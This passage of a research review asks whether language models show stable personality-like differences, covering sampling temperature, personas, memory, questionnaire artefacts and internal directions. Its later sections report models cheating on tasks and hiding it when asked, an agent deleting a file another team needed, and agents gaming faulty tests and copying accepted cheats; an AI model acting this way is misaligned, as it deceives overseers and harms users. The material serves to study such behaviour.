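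Two new instances of one model, given the same input, have the same probabilities for every possible answer, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. Their answers differ only because the program picks tokens at random. Clonal mollies, in contrast, are genetically identical but differ from one another from their first day.

A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the program always picks the most likely token, and above 0 it samples (*LLMbench*, 2026). A temperature of *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2 at temperature 1. At temperature 2 these become √0.8 ≈ 0.89 and √0.2 ≈ 0.45, which rescale to 0.67 and 0.33. But if "yes" starts at 0.99, it is still about 0.91 at temperature 2.

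Raising the temperature doesn't turn one model into many individuals. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) found that answers stayed highly stable at temperatures from 0 to 2, and describes the variation between runs as noise around one fixed judgment. In *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), people gave an average of 38.4 different associations to a word, while repeated model runs gave 14.5 for Mistral, 6.8 for Llama and 1.4 for Qwen.

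Suppose 100 new instances answer a question and 70 say yes. Those 70 are no more agreeable than the other 30, because every instance has the same 70% chance of saying yes if researchers run it again from the same starting text. The among-individual variance is 0 and the within-individual variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so repeatability (R) is 0. A random choice in an instance lasts only as long as the text that contains it, whereas a chance difference in a fly's wiring stays in its brain.

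### What conversation and memory add

Each token an instance produces becomes part of its input, so an early random choice can affect the rest of the conversation. Many systems also save notes from a conversation and add them to the input of later ones. Instances with different histories can then differ for reasons other than chance.

In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) had ten agents, all running on the same Llama 2 model, move around a simulated space, exchange messages and keep summaries of what had happened. Nine of the ten started with the same type on the Myers–Briggs personality questionnaire, but after 100 steps the agents fell into five types. This is weak evidence of personality. The questionnaire splits each of its four scales in the middle, and the agents started near the middle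 on three of them, so small shifts could change an agent's type. The researchers also tested each agent only once after the interaction, so they could not tell whether its new type would last.

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents with saved memories for about twelve weeks. What the agents wrote on their own initiative became easier to tell apart, but their conversations with one another did not. The researchers caution that this measure reflects each agent's concerns and behaviour, not a stable personality. The agents also ran on four different models, but two used the same Claude model and two the same Gemini model, so comparing the agents within each pair would better show what memory contributes.

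The best evidence so far comes from Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. They gave 50 agents on one model different personas and let them write their own memories while they communicated. Across ten runs from the same starting point, some pairs repeatedly formed lasting contacts, more often than the agents' general sociability would predict. Memories started afresh in each run, so something in the personas must have carried over. However, the researchers found this only with their main combination of personas and model.

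They also swapped personas or memories between an agent with an authoritarian persona and 20 others. Either swap moved an agent's scores on a set of personality tests about 60% of the way towards the other agent's. The two effects add up to more than 100%, probably because an agent's persona influences the memories it writes, so the effects overlap. Every swap involved the same authoritarian agent, and the figure might have been different with another.

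Tallam (2026) ran a smaller experiment in *Layered Mutability*, giving a model a self-description that favoured quick, decisive answers and letting it save memories. Its decisiveness score rose from 2.0 to 7.0. When Tallam restored the original, more careful description but kept the memories, the score fell only to 5.4. The share of the change that remained was (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68. The experiment used only five tasks, which another model scored. Deleting the memories too would have removed the change entirely, because the input would have been identical to the original, whereas no animal can be returned so completely to its starting state.

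*Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026) gives each agent an adapter, a small set of extra weights that encodes its experiences. Such agents could behave differently even when given the same input, much as clonal animals do.

Memory also makes retesting harder. If researchers ask the same question twice in one conversation, the first answer is part of the input for the second, and the model may repeat it. Alisch's team avoided this by copying each agent's complete state at set times and testing the copy, which left the original undisturbed.

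### Which entity has the dispositions

Philosophers have approached the question by asking what a user is talking to. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), argued that it is a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of one conversation. He attributes "quasi-beliefs" to it, meaning that its behaviour can be interpreted as if it had beliefs. This is a low standard, and Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes him as saying that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map meets it.

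Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that Chalmers settles on the thread by ruling out other candidates. He rules out the model because it is abstract, doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to another. He rules out a particular computer because a conversation may move from a server in New York to one in Texas between messages. Another candidate is a "virtual instance", which is the model running on one conversation, whichever computers are used. An instance can move between servers, but it ends if the service switches models, for example to pass a hard question to a slower reasoning model. A thread continues through both kinds of change because it is a chain of instances, each of which takes over the conversation so far.

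Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them when choosing later ones. For example, researchers found that when Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, it had represented the final word, "rabbit", before it began the second line. A different model taking over halfway would receive only the text and might end the line differently. Congdon also objects to threads, because a program could switch models after every token and probably still produce coherent text, so it is hard to say where a thread would be.

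The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting conversational partner is an illusion, because too little connects one step of processing to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored results are a much richer connection than the transcript. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) also argue against him and defend the possibility that the characters in conversations have minds.

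Beckmann and Butlin also suggest that the individual might be a persona. On one version of this view, a new individual begins whenever the persona changes within a conversation. On another, every appearance of a persona on the same model belongs to one individual. Shanahan (2025) points out in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* that instances have no access to each other's memories, so defenders of the second version have to explain how instances can form one mind.

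Another natural objection is that a persona is a personality rather than an individual, since two people can have similar characters and one person's character can change. This is especially serious for research on traits, because if a change of character always means a new individual, no individual can ever be inconsistent, and repeatability is high by definition. Researchers can avoid this problem by identifying a persona by the prompt that sets it up, just as the dot of paint identifies an animal, and then testing whether its behaviour stays the same.

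People can also recognise a character before deciding what has it. *This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) compares judging that a reply is "so Claude" to recognising David Gilmour's guitar style in an unfamiliar solo. Another model could have the same style, just as another guitarist could copy Gilmour's. Loi has not tested whether people can reliably recognise Claude's style, but proposes blind tests with the familiar phrases removed.

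Researchers can measure traits without settling this debate. They can test how much behaviour varies between models, between personas on the same model and between conversations with the same persona, much as the molly researchers separated differences between mothers, differences between siblings and changes within each fish.

### The fixed-output trap

Whichever individual researchers choose, they need a meaningful way to repeat the test. Many set the temperature at or near 0 to make their results reproducible, as an early set of psychological tests for models did in *Who is ChatGPT?* (2023). But if a model always gives its most likely answer, asking the same question ten times produces the same answer ten times. The within-individual variance is then 0:

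R = among-individual variance / (among-individual variance + 0) = 1

R is 1 whenever at least two models give different answers, however small the difference. If all the models agree, R is 0/0, which is undefined. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) describes a similar problem with effect sizes, which very uniform answers can inflate or make impossible to calculate.

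Suppose lasting differences between models have a variance of 1, and each model's particular reactions to the wording of a question have a variance of 3. With a single wording, both count as differences between models, so R = (1 + 3) / (1 + 3 + 0) = 1, even though three quarters of that variance comes from reactions to the wording. With many wordings, the reactions count as variation within each model, and R = 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25.

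A higher temperature doesn't solve the problem. If sampling adds a variance of 4 to the single-wording test, R falls from 1 to 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5, although the models haven't changed. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) warns that commercial models can give slightly different answers even at temperature 0. R might then be 0.99, which looks more like a real finding than 1 does but is no more informative.

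The variation should come from rewordings, different tasks and different occasions. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) kept the temperature at 0 but used six versions of its instructions. The questions must also vary in direction, so that agreeing with some means the opposite of agreeing with others. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), five of 56 models gave the same number for every item on a personality questionnaire, even for items with opposite meanings.

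The time between tests matters less for a model than for an animal. A spider tested again after a month may have grown or gone hungry, so consistent behaviour is evidence of a lasting trait. A model with the same weights and input has not changed in that time. A useful retest therefore needs a different preceding conversation, new memories or an updated model.

### Models as relatives

Trained models are not independent subjects, because developers often make a new model by training an older one further. Two models with different names may therefore share most of their training. Biologists face the same problem when they compare related species, which may be alike because they inherited a trait from the same ancestor. *PhyloLM* (2024) infers a family tree of language models and uses it to predict how well they perform.

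Suppose researchers test ten models from each of four developers. The variance is 3 between developers, 1 between models from the same developer and 4 within each model. If the researchers ignore the developers, R = (3 + 1) / (3 + 1 + 4) = 0.5. Among models from one developer, R = 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, so much of the apparent individuality comes from differences between developers. Counting each model as a separate observation can also exaggerate the evidence for a link between two traits. If cautious models also tend to be polite, 40 models may provide little more evidence than four independent ones, just as many fights between two lines of trout provided little more evidence than a single observation.

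Models from different developers also learn from much of the same internet text, often by similar methods. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests shared data, training methods and architecture as causes.

These correlations are weaker evidence of shared training than they seem, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If half the outcomes are yes (1) and half are no (0), the outcomes have a variance of 0.25. If two forecasters then make unrelated guesses, each with a variance of 0.0625, their errors still have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8. Comparing the forecasts separately for questions with the same outcome would remove this effect.

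## Whether language models show stable differences in behaviour

Some researchers who look for personality in language models compare different trained models, while others compare personas on a single model. Results from the two designs can seem to conflict when they concern different questions.

### How models rate words

In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff had ten models rate 107,083 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting, how concrete or how moral each word is. Every model rated every word five times at temperature 1, so its answers could vary. The researchers treated each of the 74.9 million ratings as a sum:

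rating = overall average + consensus + bias + idiosyncrasy + noise

Consensus is how far the models together rate a word above or below the overall average. Bias is one model's tendency to rate all words high or low. Idiosyncrasy is a model's own response to a particular word, and noise is what changes between repetitions. Suppose the models give "thunder" an average of 5 for excitement, but one model always gives it about 7. If that model rates every word two points higher than the others, the difference is bias. If it rates "thunder" higher but "carnival" lower, the difference is idiosyncrasy.

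The method is a relative of repeatability that splits the among-individual variance in two. On average, consensus accounted for 32.1% of the variance and idiosyncrasy for 16.9%. Consensus is the same for every model, so we can leave it out, much as a researcher might subtract a general slowing that affects every fish. The share of idiosyncrasy in the remaining variance is then

16.9 / (100 − 32.1) ≈ 0.25

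Bias also differs between models, so the repeatability of a model's rating of a given word is at least about 0.25, compared with an average of 0.37 for animal behaviour. Idiosyncrasy ranged from 4.8% on the scale for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% on the scale for how masculine or feminine it seems.

All five repetitions used the same instructions, so a model's reaction to the instructions could be mistaken for a reaction to the word. A second analysis makes this less likely. Kriegmair and Wulff predicted each model's idiosyncrasies on one scale from those on the other 13, which had different instructions. The model's own idiosyncrasies were 1.7 to 3.4 times as informative as those of other models. The ten models therefore show stable differences, at least when they rate single words. It is still unknown whether a model that rates "thunder" as exciting also behaves differently in other tasks.

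### Recognising a model by its answers

In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires, five times in English and five times in Chinese. They asked each question in a separate conversation so the models could not copy their earlier answers. A computer program trained on the other rounds correctly identified which model had produced a set of answers about 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. A program trained only on English answers identified up to 78% of the Chinese ones.

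Some models often gave no usable answer, even after five attempts. This happened with 37.8% of questions for DeepSeek-V3.2 but only 1.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. The pattern of missing answers alone was enough to identify a model at least two thirds of the time. The two Claude models had nearly the same profile, but the two Gemini models had clearly different ones.

These results are good evidence that models differ consistently, but they don't show that the differences are in personality. A model could be very easy to recognise just because it answers "4" to every question.

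### Rewording the questions

An early study, *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli, 2023), gave models the same personality questions in three equivalent wordings. The same model got significantly different scores depending on the wording.

In a much larger study, *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) collected more than two million answers from 25 models, the largest with 685 billion weights. They used some questionnaires designed for people and others designed for language models. As Bin Tareaf (2026) notes in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, the scores were unstable when the researchers paraphrased the questions, changed their order or included earlier conversation.

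Earlier conversation can also make answers more consistent. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a 120-item personality test with three different wordings of the answer options. GPT-3.5-Turbo got the same score under all three wordings on only 12% of the items when asked each question separately, but on 70% when the earlier questions and answers stayed in the conversation. Keeping this history also shifted the model's personality scores. The extra consistency probably comes from the transcript, which gives the model examples to follow, so it is poor evidence of a lasting trait.

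An earlier workshop paper, *Personality at Scale* (Tosato, Lemay and colleagues, 2024), found that conversation history usually made answers more variable, except in large models that were asked one question at a time. Sandhan's team also asked one question at a time, and the model that used the history least was a small one, so the two results may be compatible.

Models may still differ consistently from one another despite this kind of instability, if they keep the same rank order. Shao's team found that rewording affected some models more than others, with GPT-5.4 changing relatively little, so some changes in order are likely. But the team tested the second wording two months after the first, and the companies may have updated some of the models in between.

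### Divorce, unemployment and other settings

*PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's personality scores change with the circumstances described to it. The researchers tested four models and two agent systems, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks in several steps. Their questionnaire measured the "Big Five" human personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset). When no setting was described, scores barely changed over five trials. The researchers then described one of 12 settings, such as being in a bar or having recently divorced, and tested the systems again.

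Some of the changes were large, given that the maximum score for each trait was 60. After the divorce prompt, GPT-4o-mini's neuroticism rose by 11.6 points and its extraversion fell by 10.3. Claude Sonnet 4 started with the lowest neuroticism, at 28, but the same prompt raised it by more than 14 points.

These changes are weaker evidence against stable traits than they seem. The prompt told the model to take the divorce into account, so a model that gave more anxious answers was following its instructions. In the previous section's terms, the researchers had changed the persona. Yu and colleagues also conclude that models often change far more than people do after such events, but their figures are hard to reconcile. They report an average change after divorce of 0.071 for Claude and 0.051 for people, but also that two of Claude's scores fell by more than 12 points.

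Both agent systems ran on GPT-4o-mini. When the researchers described a new location, the conscientiousness score of GPT-4o-mini itself typically fell by about 2 points, but AutoGen, one of the agent systems, fell by nearly 20 in several locations. The same model can therefore be fairly stable in one program and very unstable in another, so a result for a model may not apply to products built on it.

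Personas given to language models are stable in some respects. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) gave models the personas of patients and repeated a clinical questionnaire in 50 separate conversations. For five of six models, scores typically varied by only 2% to 4%. But scores drifted upwards in four of five models during longer conversations on neutral subjects.

*Stick to your Role!* (2024) directly tested whether a set of characters played by the same model kept their rank order on personal values after conversations on different topics. All the models were less stable than people, and some model families were much more stable than others. These models are now old, and newer ones may be more stable.

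### What the questionnaires measure

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff argue in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* that questionnaires mostly fail to measure personality in models. They tested 56 models with 29 measures of personality and risk-taking, including questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries.

Their method depends on pairs of items with opposite meanings, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". On a scale from 1 to 5, an anxious respondent might answer 4 and 2. A respondent who simply prefers high numbers might answer 4 and 4. The researchers separate the two tendencies like this:

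trait = (first answer − second answer) / 2

bias = (first answer + second answer) / 2 − 3

The anxious respondent has a trait score of 1 and a bias of 0, and the other respondent has the reverse.

Among 20,993 people, those who agreed more with the worried statements tended to agree less with the calm ones, with a correlation of −0.82. Among the 56 models the correlation was +0.68, so models that agreed more with one set also tended to agree more with the other. If *r* is this correlation, the share of the differences due to bias is (1 + *r*) / 2, which is 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five traits, bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the differences between people and 81% to 90% of those between models.

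Tasks were no better than questionnaires. A model may seem to like risk because it tends to choose option B, which happens to be the risky lottery. The models' answers looked highly consistent on measures where nearly all the items were scored in the same direction, but the consistency almost disappeared when the items were balanced between the two directions. Proprietary models such as Claude and GPT-5.4 had about half as much bias as the freely available ones, but still more than the average person.

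Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues seem to contradict this in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). They gave 18 models two personality questionnaires and 11 tests of related characteristics, and reported evidence that some models produce reliable and valid scores. But they gave the models personas and tested how well the models could imitate human traits, whereas Meyer's team compared models in their default state.

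Both findings can be true, because reliability, like repeatability, depends on how much the individuals in the sample differ. Suppose one model plays 100 characters, from very calm to very anxious. The anxious characters score high on two different anxiety questionnaires and the calm ones score low, so the questionnaires agree. Now suppose 56 models answer without a persona, and all present themselves as fairly calm. They differ little in anxiety, so most of the differences in their scores come from how they use the scale.

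Personas differ widely. When Yu and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be high, medium or low in extraversion, it scored about 53, 35 and 21 respectively.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust the reliability figures in the persona research. Meyer and colleagues want the figures rechecked, because a tendency to choose high numbers can make unbalanced questionnaires look reliable. Researchers could easily test this by correlating opposite items across the personas. If the correlation is strongly negative, as it is in people, the personas do differ in the traits.

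Meyer and colleagues also found that each model's bias was fairly stable in size and direction, especially within one type of test. On the thin definition of personality, a stable preference for high numbers still counts as personality, and so does a stable error in a thermostat's sensor. The models may therefore pass the test for consistency even though the traits are misnamed.

### What models report and what they do

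Consistent questionnaire scores may not match a model's behaviour. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models with strongly marked personas rated themselves almost the same on the sixth and eighteenth turns of a conversation, but observers' ratings of how strongly the models showed those personas fell by about 3 to 4 points over the same period.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. Researchers should therefore measure a tendency to cheat by giving models opportunities to cheat rather than by asking them about it.

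### Cheating in different models

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched in December 2026, records how often models cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. Each version of a scenario runs five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). In one scenario, a model that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

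OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. With 25 scenarios and at least five runs of each, this gap is too large to be due to chance, though the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which cheated in 1.1% of runs, could easily be. Google's other models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%, so a model's developer is only a rough guide to how often it cheats.

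This is the best evidence that models differ in behaviour that matters to users. But a model's average doesn't show how consistent it is across scenarios. A model that cheats in 20% of runs might cheat every time in five scenarios and never in the other 20, or in one run out of five in every scenario. Only the second pattern would be a general tendency to cheat. Researchers could distinguish the two by comparing each model's results across scenarios.

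The tracker also allows a rough test for a behavioural syndrome. Gray Swan measures how easily users can get past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on both of these tests and on cheating, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and then Gemini 4 Neon. However, three models would finish in the same order on two unrelated tests one time in six by chance, and two of these models are close relatives. A convincing test would need results for many models from several developers.

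### Cheating in different situations

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) varied whether agents worked alone or could see a teammate's work. Agents received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. They could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code just to pass the test, which the instructions forbade. Of the agents running on the model GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when they worked alone. This rose to 94% when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, and was 4% when they could see only honest work.

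Vaid tested different agents in each situation, as the study of hungry and fed spiders did, but this matters much less when the agents are interchangeable instances of one model.

To see whether models keep their order when the situation changes, we can compare three OpenAI models that Vaid tested with different numbers of accepted cheats in view:

| Accepted cheats in view | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-4.1 |
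|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 17% | 9% |
| One | 96% | 58% | 86% |
| Three | 100% | 68% | 94% |

Luna cheated most in every situation, which is consistent with a stable tendency. The order of the other two models, GPT-4.1 and Terra, depended on the situation. Each figure comes from about 78 agents, so the difference between 17% and 9% could be due to chance, but the difference between 58% and 86% could not. GPT-4.1 is clearly more sensitive to a teammate's example than Terra is, so a test without teammates would not reliably show which of them cheats more in a team.

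Among these three models, the situation mattered more than the model. A single accepted cheat raised their average cheating rate from 23% to 80%, while the models' averages over the three situations ranged only from 48% to 80%. Including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 would make the differences between models much larger, because it never cheated in Vaid's experiments. It also reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

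Claude's record is good evidence of a stable tendency in this kind of task. The tendency may not hold in other tasks or in related models. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Small changes to the instructions also had large effects. When the instructions included a sentence stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents cheated even though no teammate had. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. To find out how often a model cheats, a developer therefore has to test it with the instructions it will actually receive.

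Seeing an accepted cheat made agents more likely to cheat for as long as the cheat stayed in the conversation. On a second problem, 70% of agents that had seen one cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. This resembles the episodic personality of the gloomy octopuses, in that the readiness to copy accepted cheats is a trait of the model but the increase in cheating is tied to a particular conversation.

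### Directions inside a model

Some researchers look for the internal causes of such behaviour. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, and certain patterns in these numbers, which researchers call directions, appear with certain kinds of content. Researchers can measure how strongly a direction is present, or add it to these numbers and see whether the output changes.

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, looked for directions linked to the Big Five traits in a small model with 8 billion weights. For each trait, they wrote 500 pairs of opposite reactions to the same situation, such as a careful and a careless response to a deadline. They then searched for directions active in only one kind of reaction. The one they chose for conscientiousness was active in 347 of the 500 conscientious reactions and 31 of the careless ones. It distinguished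 the two kinds of reaction just as well after they reworded the sentences, so it was not just detecting particular words.

The researchers then strengthened or reversed each direction while the model gave advice about a separate set of situations. The table shows the share of choices that expressed a high level of the trait:

| Trait | Direction reversed | No change | Direction strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
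| Extraversion | 40% | 45% | 66% |
| Neuroticism | 10% | 21% | 44% |
| Agreeableness | 63% | 71% | 78% |
| Conscientiousness | 83% | 87% | 90% |
| Openness | 52% | 52% | 54% |

The model still gave coherent advice, so the researchers had not simply damaged it. But the effect on openness was very small. Telling the model to adopt a persona also changed its extraversion from 21% at one extreme to 57% at the other, a larger change than the internal direction produced.

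The same changes affected the model's scores on tests of social skills. Zhang and colleagues think the pattern of gains and losses matches what psychologists find in people. This is less convincing, because with five traits and many skills, some matches are likely by chance, and because strengthening neuroticism improved the model's "capacity for social warmth", which few psychologists would have predicted.

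The experiment by Zhang and colleagues is in one respect better evidence of a cause than the cortisol findings in trout. They changed one internal quantity in an otherwise identical model and its behaviour changed, whereas the two trout lines may also have differed in unrelated genes.

In another respect the trout are better evidence, because cortisol differed naturally between fish and researchers could use those differences to predict which line would win. Zhang and colleagues found a way to control extraversion, but they studied only one model, so they could not show that models differ in extraversion because the direction is stronger in some than in others. Comparing models would also be harder than comparing fish. Cortisol is the same molecule in every trout, but each model has its own internal directions, and there is no common unit for comparing them.

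Personas offer a way around this, because one model can run many of them. Researchers could measure a direction while each persona discusses a neutral topic, then test whether the measurement predicts how that persona behaves in a different task. This would be much closer to the trout experiments.

Internal measurements can also reflect the situation rather than a lasting trait. Vaid trained a detector on a small Llama model to recognise when the instructions permitted cheating. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant having explicit permission, agents that had seen a cheat accepted scored 0.49. Like a trout's cortisol, which rises during confinement, this reading depends on circumstances, and it would change as soon as the agent started a new conversation.

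### A verdict on each condition

The table covers trained models and personas, but not new instances of one model, which have no lasting differences between them.

| Condition | Trained models | Personas on one model |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can recognise the individual again | Yes, if the developer keeps the version fixed | Yes, by the prompt |
| There are others to compare it with | Yes, though many are closely related | Yes |
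| Researchers repeat the same test | Yes, but often with identical wording | Yes |
| Differences last from test to test | Yes, for word ratings and patterns of answers | Yes between conversations, with some drift within them |
| Individuals keep their order when the situation changes | Partly | Partly, and less than people do |
| One behaviour predicts a different one | Not shown beyond similar tests | Between questionnaires, but less clearly for behaviour |
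| There is a known internal basis | A means of control in one model, but no explanation of differences between models | Not shown |

Trained models meet the four basic conditions about as well as many of the animals do. The evidence is weakest for the sixth condition, because researchers have measured cheating, word ratings and questionnaire answers mostly in separate studies of different models. As a result, nobody knows whether a model that cheats often is also unusual in other ways. Testing the same 20 or 30 models on several unrelated tasks, each in several situations, would help to settle this.
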